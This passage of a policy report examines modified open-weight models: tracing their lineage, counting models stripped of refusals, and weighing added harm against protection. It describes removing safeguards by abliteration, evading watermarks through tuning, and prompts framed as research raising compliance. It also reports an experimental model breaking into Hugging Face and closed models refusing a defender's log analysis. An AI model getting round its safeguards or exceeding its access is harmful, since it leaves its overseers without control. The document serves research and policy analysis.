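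The developer can make accidental matches extremely rare. If a reply encodes 32 binary digits and an unrelated model has an even chance of getting each one right, it will match the whole code about once in 4.3 billion attempts. The larger risk is that later training erases the mark. *KinGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data erased one earlier kind of mark, Chain&Hash, and made another unreliable. KinGuard's own mark survived, but defences against harmful tuning have often done worse in independent tests than in their inventors' own, and the same may be true of marks.

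Marks can't help trace models that developers have already released without them. They also have to remain secret, since a modifier who learned the prompt that reveals a mark could train the model to answer it differently.

### What later changes do to the evidence

Fine-tuning rarely hides a model's origin from a comparison of weights. One model studied by Zhu and colleagues had been trained on a further 750 billion tokens, equal to 37.5% of its parent's training, and the test still matched it to its parent. That is slightly more than the one-third threshold at which the EU would treat a modifier as a provider. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) found that similarity scores from some older methods dropped clearly for some fine-tuned models, while its own method, which follows the computation inside the model, gave scores close to 1.

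**Merging** is harder to trace because it mixes the weights of several parents. *SELF* (2025) compared three methods that examine a model's internals, testing them on 65 models from seven families. At a 1% false-positive rate, the methods found 98%, 89% and 63% of the true relationships, but all three missed a merged model that contained only a little of the parent. Merging also quickly erased the two older marks in the KinGuard tests.

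Compression affects tracing differently depending on the method. Storing weights less precisely keeps them close to their original values, so comparing weights still works, although it may not distinguish the original from its compressed copies. The marks in *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026) also survived this kind of compression. Pruning, which removes parts of the model, can make tracing harder. *CTCC* (2025) reports that ProFLingo, a method based on specially constructed prompts, worked fairly well after fine-tuning and merging but poorly after pruning. Zhu and colleagues nevertheless identified which layers Meta had used from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to make two smaller ones.

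**Training a new model on an old one's outputs** does not give the two models shared weights. Zhu and colleagues' test is designed to classify such a model as independent. Comparing the two models' answers might reveal the imitation, but similar training data could also explain the resemblance. A secret mark would probably not carry over unless the outputs happened to include the secret reply. Tracing is therefore weakest for industrial-scale distillation, which American officials accused Moonshot of.

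### Ten false matches from an accurate test

Suppose an investigator compares one suspect model with 10,000 candidate parents, using a test that wrongly matches unrelated models only 0.1% of the time. The expected number of false matches is

$$10{,}000 \times 0.001 = 10$$

If the true parent is on the list and the test has a 90% chance of finding it, the investigator can expect about 10.9 matches, of which 0.9 will be correct. Each match therefore has about a one in twelve chance of being the parent. At the 1% false-positive rate used in the *SELF* comparison, the investigator could expect about 100 false matches instead of 10.

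To keep the chance of any false match below 5%, the test would need a false-positive rate of about one in 200,000. The p-values from Zhu and colleagues' first test are far smaller than that, so comparing weights could work for a search this large. Comparing answers is better suited to checking one suspected parent. When Nikolić and colleagues specified the candidate in advance, nearly all matches were correct.

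A shorter list of possible originals also reduces false matches. Testing a model against the 161 originals that account for most fine-tuned models would produce 0.16 false matches on average at a 0.1% false-match rate. Searching for a model's descendants is riskier. If a developer found a dangerous flaw in its model and tested all 2.9 million models on Hugging Face for descent from it, the same rate would wrongly flag about 2,900. A hub that automatically suspended every match would punish many people who had never used the developer's model.

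### Who made the change

Tracing a model's origins does not necessarily identify the people who trained or leaked it. Zhu and colleagues confirmed from the weights of Miqu-70B, a model from the French company Mistral that leaked online, that it was related to Meta's Llama 2. That result could not show who at Mistral had trained the model or who had leaked it.

The same problem arises when several parties modify a model in turn. In the earlier example, a software firm tuned Gemma and sold it to a bank, which tuned it again. If the bank's model no longer refuses requests that Gemma would refuse, a lineage test will point to Gemma whether the firm or the bank caused the change. An investigator who obtained the firm's version could test its refusals and narrow down when they were lost, but the firm may have no reason to keep or share a copy.

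Identifying the modifier therefore requires records from outside the model:

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Hub account | Which account uploaded the file, and when | Whether the account holder trained the model |
| Signed upload | That the holder of a digital key approved this exact file | Who holds the key, unless someone has checked |
| Record signed during training | Which data and software produced the file | Who ordered the training, unless the record includes a verified identity |
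| Fine-tuning service's customer file | Who paid for the training and supplied the data | What happened to the model after download |

Account records are easy to misread because people can upload models they didn't make. Horwitz and colleagues found many exact duplicates on Hugging Face, which appear when people download a popular model and upload it again. Someone could do the same with a stranger's harmful model.

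A digital signature lets anyone check whether a file has been altered since it was signed. The signer's software calculates a short code from the file and locks it with a private key, and the matching public key is used for the check. If a hub had verified the signer's identity, it could link the file to that person. Erfan and colleagues describe tools that also create signed records during training, including details of the data and computing environment. Some use special hardware to make the records harder to fake. If the tools' designers chose to record which grader a modifier used, the record could also show whether the modifier had penalised the model's written reasoning.

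Like a duty to register, these tracing methods work best with people willing to be identified. The UK AI Security Institute compares lineage tests and marks to fingerprints in criminal investigations, which are useful even though a careful person can avoid leaving them. The comparison is apt, except that a lineage test identifies only the original model, not the person who modified it.

### A blind trial

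The existing tests are hard to compare because their inventors mostly chose the models themselves, and the answers were known in advance. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) describes a shared benchmark, LeafBench, with 149 versions of seven base models, including fine-tuned, merged and distilled ones. Organizers of a blind trial could build on it by creating new derivatives and keeping their ancestry secret until every team had submitted its answers.

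The derivatives should include several generations of fine-tuning, compressed copies, models trained on another model's outputs, and merges in which the parent's share varies. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) varied that share from 10% to 90% when testing its own mark. Separate teams should try to disguise some of the models. The testers would first have only query access, then receive the weights. They would have to name the immediate parent or answer that it was not on the list.

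The trial would also need many unrelated models. If a test makes no mistakes in $n$ independent comparisons, the organisers can be 95% confident that its false-positive rate is below about $3/n$. Confirming a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 comparisons without an error, and confirming a rate below one in 200,000 takes about 600,000 such comparisons. *SetPrint* (2026), a method that compares how models' answers change when a prompt contains typing errors, used 13 source models and 149 targets, which gives at most 1,937 pairs, too few to confirm even the 0.1% rate.

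A second part of the trial should test whether investigators can identify who modified a model. Volunteers would tune models and publish them in different ways. Some would sign their work, some would use a fine-tuning service, and some would give the file to a friend to upload. The investigators would receive the records that a court could order a host to provide, and would have to name whoever ran the training. If they succeeded only with volunteers who had signed their work or used a service that checked their identity, a legal duty on modifiers would mostly reach people who had already chosen to be traceable.

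## How much modification adds to harm and to protection

An investigator who traces a harmful model to its source still has to work out whether the modification mattered. If the culprit could have got the same help from an unmodified model or a search engine, a rule against modifying models would not have prevented the harm. The usual measure is marginal risk, the harm that something adds beyond what people could do without it. For modified open-weight models it is

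$$\Delta = H(\text{all tools}) - H(\text{all tools except modified open-weight models})$$

where $H$ is the harm to expect when people have a given set of tools. The other tools include closed models, unmodified open-weight models, search engines and ordinary software.

Suppose 100 fraudsters use a model without refusals. If it disappeared, 70 might do equally well with an unmodified open-weight model, 20 might trick a closed chatbot into giving some help, and 10 might give up. The marginal risk is the harm those 10 do with the model, plus any extra harm the 20 do with it compared with using the chatbot.

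A comparison with a world that also lacked the unmodified open-weight models would measure the marginal risk of publishing weights at all. Whether a harm depends on modification affects who should act. If it does, there is a case for duties on modifiers and for safeguards that survive further training. If an unmodified model would have been enough, those measures would not prevent the harm, and the case for acting applies instead to the developer that released the model. Protective benefits need the same comparison, because a defender who used an open model might have managed with something else.

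Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI estimated its marginal risk by comparing a maliciously tuned version with other models. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call marginal risk a moving target. They add that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without refusals have appeared since its release.

### Counts of models without safeguards

Casper estimated in *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, a talk from late 2025, that people had deliberately removed the safeguards from about 7,000 models. He got the figure by searching Hugging Face for "uncensored" and "abliterated", labels for models altered so that they no longer refuse requests.

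Other researchers counted differently. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) started from known uncensored models and datasets and followed their links to others. In *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched for 18 terms. NPR published a newer figure in May 2026 in *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The fullest count is *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs.

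| Count | Period | Number | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Published August 2025 | 11,598 | Linked models, including some that never had safeguards |
| Sokhansanj | To 9 September 2025 | 8,608 | Repositories of text-generating models that match a search term |
| Casper | Late 2025 | About 7,000 | Search results for two words |
| NPR | May 2026 | Over 6,000, up from about 600 in 2024 | Models labelled "abliterated" |
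| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | 12,360 | Repositories that an AI classifier linked to safeguard removal |

Only 3,471 of the repositories in the 10a Labs count hold original modified models. Another 8,164 hold compressed copies, 547 hold merges and 178 hold datasets. The whole collection equals about 0.4% of the 2.9 million models on Hugging Face. One catalogue of abliterated models, updated hourly, lists more than 15,000.

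All these figures contain errors. 10a Labs did not check its classifier against human judgement, and Sokhansanj included the search term "roleplay", which might match models that had nothing removed. Even so, the growth is real. People published about 89 original modified models a month in the 22 months before an automated tool for removing refusals appeared in November 2025, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after.

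### Why counts and downloads don't measure harm

Sokhansanj found 43.1 million downloads, not counting 837 repositories for which no figure was available. That is only slightly more than the 38.4 million for a single ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hugging Face doesn't publish how many different people download a model. One person may download the same file each time they start a new cloud machine, and people who copy it from a friend aren't counted.

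A popular model can also lack safeguards without anyone having modified it. The most downloaded model that Lin and colleagues identified was Mistral-7B-v0.1, with over 19 million downloads. Mistral had released it as a pretrained model without safeguards, so nobody needed to remove any. By comparison, the LessWrong post *what does abliteration actually cost* examined one of the most popular models from a prolific modifier, which had about 216,000 downloads.

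Software built on these models is slightly better evidence of how much they are used. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the rest as ambiguous. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%. But these are published programs rather than attacks, and many may have no users besides their authors. The number of new projects began to climb in mid-2025, months before the automated tool appeared, and 10a Labs attributes the rise to easier installation. A sudden increase in the supply of modified models therefore needn't lead to a similar increase in their use.

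Modification clearly changes how models answer. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied fully or partly with 80.0% of the requests, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. These figures measure compliance and don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone do harm. Some requests tested EU and Chinese regulatory categories, so the gap doesn't only reflect requests involving physical danger.

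### Terrorist planning

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, in a pilot published in July 2026. Outsiders had removed refusals from two of the open-weight models. The testers graded nearly 2,500 answers to requests for help with terrorism, and did not try again when a model refused. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return.

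The two stripped models complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Across the models as a group, compliance rose from 17% when the requester declared a harmful purpose to 42% when the requester claimed to be a researcher.

Whether a terrorist would need a modified model depends on the subject. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, so removing refusals could make a big difference there. They complied with roughly two thirds of requests about operational security and autonomous operations, so an unmodified model would usually have been enough for those.

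The evidence from real plots is less informative. Tech Against Terrorism's incident tracker lists more than 30 cases, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI gave practical help with a plot or attack. The totals cover at least 11 tools and don't separate modified models from ordinary chatbots. They also don't show that anyone died because of the AI's help. NPR reports that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. NPR also reports that people have planned mass violence using popular chatbots with their guardrails in place.

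### Sexual images of children and non-consenting adults

The strongest evidence of harm from modified models concerns images. Casper considers sexual deepfakes one of the first areas where AI is having widespread and devastating effects. He cites the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works to remove child sexual abuse images from the internet. The charity has observed that offenders prefer open models because they can run them offline on their own devices, where hardly anyone can moderate or detect what they make.

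That advantage comes from having the weights, even unmodified. Modification adds control over the result, such as the ability to reliably produce a particular person's likeness. Hawkins and colleagues found thousands of deepfake models on public hubs, which suggests that many people did not get what they wanted from the original models.

Users may need to do less of this training now. AI Forensics found undressing tools on Hugging Face that visitors could use without training anything, although their builders may have used tuned models. Closed services have this problem too. NPR reports that people have used popular chatbots to make deepfake images of child abuse.

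The main counts of uncensored models miss much of this harm. Sokhansanj left out image generators, partly because people commonly modify them and run them at home, which makes them harder to track. Text models contribute less to the harm. Lin and colleagues found 52 web applications that ran on uncensored text models. Many of the applications were for erotic role-play, some of which involved children.

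### Cyber attacks and the government evaluations

For cyber attacks, removing refusals seems to add little at present, because the leading Chinese open-weight models often help without being modified. In the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the unmodified model refused none of ten tasks that involved writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. It did refuse most of a separate set of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose.

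In biology, by contrast, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often than American models but less often than other Chinese ones, so a modifier would have more refusals left to remove. CAISI graded the answers for willingness and detail, not accuracy. It did not test a version without safeguards, and it describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model.

UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks, but its limited ability restricted what it could achieve. In 41 exploit tasks, it never ran code of its choice on the target, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. It completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. Removing refusals would not close that gap, though further training on hacking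 might.

Open-weight models also make attempts cheaper. AISI estimated that one long run on the same simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5, which got about as far. An attacker who tries many targets would benefit from the lower price without modifying the model.

Known incidents provide little evidence that attackers needed modified models. For example, the model that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 was OpenAI's own experimental model, not a modified public release.

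Criminals have shown interest in uncensored models. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about them on three underground forums, and NPR describes a forum user who recommended the automated removal tool to someone planning scam calls. Sokhansanj cites researchers who produced ransomware using both an uncensored model and a more capable one that still had safeguards. In that experiment, the uncensored model would have added only what the safeguarded model would have refused to do. The forum posts are weaker evidence of added harm, because they show what criminals want to use but not what they could have done without it.

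### Hugging Face's investigation

The same break-in is the best example of protection. When closed models refused to analyse the attack log, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 and finished the analysis in hours. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies the closed models as Claude Opus and Fable.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company also kept the attacker's data, and the stolen credentials mentioned in it, in-house by running GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

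The marginal benefit was the time saved and the privacy of the data. Hugging Face might have saved some of that time with a closed model if it had already had special access for security work. Hall quotes Hanna Foerster, a computer science researcher at Cambridge, as saying that some providers offer such access to people studying defence, but academics studying attacks find it much harder to get. Keeping the data private would have been harder with an outside provider.

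Hugging Face names the official release of GLM-5.2 and mentions no changes to it. The case therefore supports publishing weights, and perhaps lighter restrictions on security work, but is weak evidence that modifying the weights helps. The model did not refuse to handle malicious code, which helped the defenders here but would also help an attacker.

Another popular example doesn't depend on open weights. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, praised Kimi K3 for fixing 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. Sacks was repeating one developer's claim on 19 July, before Moonshot was due to publish the weights, so the developer was presumably using a model on somebody else's servers.

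### Research and added safeguards

Some safety research requires access to a model's weights, including most of the tamper-resistance tests described earlier and outside researchers' studies of internal activations. AISI says its Model Transparency team depends on access to weights for some of its work. Modifying a model in such research is often protective, because researchers have to damage a safeguard to find out how strong it is.

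Government evaluations show a more practical benefit of open weights. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so it didn't have to send sensitive questions to a Chinese company. When CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested Kimi K3, the weights were not yet public. The two agencies say the way the model was hosted limited them to a selective set of tests.

People also modify models to make them safer, as with the hardened Llama models in TamperBench. There seems to be no count of such models to compare with the counts of uncensored ones, partly because they have no agreed label.

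Even with a good count of the modifications that add safeguards and those that remove them, their effects would be hard to compare. A company that trains GLM-5.2 to refuse exploit requests protects its own service from misuse, but an attacker can download the original. By contrast, anyone can use an uncensored model that one person has made and shared. Added safeguards therefore help most against accidents and casual misuse inside a particular product.

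Uncensored models have protective uses too. People interviewed by NPR mentioned catching criminals, cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. An ordinary model would plausibly refuse to help with these tasks, but NPR gives no figures for how often people use uncensored models for them.

### How the balance may shift

Removing a model's refusals adds most to harm when the model can do the harmful task and its safeguards would otherwise have worked. It adds nothing if the model can't do the task or would have done it anyway. Today's Chinese models mostly help with exploit development without being modified. If their developers train later versions to refuse, total harm may fall, but a larger share of the remaining harm will depend on modification.

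Greater cyber ability will help both attackers and defenders. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. Defenders gain more if they can act first, and AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as defenders' time to prepare. AISI estimates this lag at four to seven months, which means open models would match the large advances of April 2026 between August and November. Kimi K3 had not matched them in July, and a similar evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro would show whether the estimate held.

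The balance between harm and protection could worsen more sharply in biology. Closed American models refuse more of the sensitive questions there, so a capable open model without refusals might offer help that people couldn't easily get elsewhere. The marginal risk could then be large even if very few people used the model. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data would reduce that risk if the missing knowledge stayed difficult to restore.

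Evaluators may also miss some changes. In a joint report on Chinese models, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that risks are increasing as these models improve and that ordinary evaluations may not detect differences in their behavior.

### Incident data that would settle more of the dispute

A useful incident record would include the exact model and version, whether anyone had modified it, what help it provided, and whether the culprit had tried other tools first. Investigators could get some of this from seized computers, since the model file may still be on the disk and a lineage test could match it to the model it was derived from.

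Researchers could then repeat the culprit's requests with the unmodified parent model, closed models and a search engine, all as they stood at the time. Graders would judge whether each answer helped as much as the modified model's, without knowing which tool had produced it. Suppose police examined 200 crimes involving AI and found modified open-weight models in 60. If another tool would have served equally well in 45 of those, modification made a difference in 15, or 7.5% of all the cases. The sample would need to include ordinary investigations, since cases in the news are likely to be the most unusual.

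Researchers could also test whether modification matters by comparing misuse before and after the automated removal tool arrived in November 2025. If it does, misuse should have increased mainly where ordinary models usually refuse, such as explosives, and much less where they already comply, such as exploit development. The comparison would have to allow for improvements in the underlying models over the same period.

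Defenders should keep matching records of which models refused a security task, what the team used instead, how long the work took, and whether the open model needed any modification. Without these records, an incident database would include the harm from open models but not the attacks they helped to stop.

Predictions would help too. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Casper and three co-authors, ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how such an attack may occur. If such an attack happens, these predictions will make it harder for people on both sides to reinterpret it to suit their earlier views.

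Incident data can't settle the dispute about catastrophes, however, because they are too rare. If attacks occurred independently at an average rate of 1.5 a year, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in two years:

$$e^{-1.5 \times 2} \approx 0.05$$

Two years without an incident would therefore be consistent with an incident rate that no government would accept. For biological weapons, regulators will have to rely on tests of what a skilled person could make a model do by modifying it.
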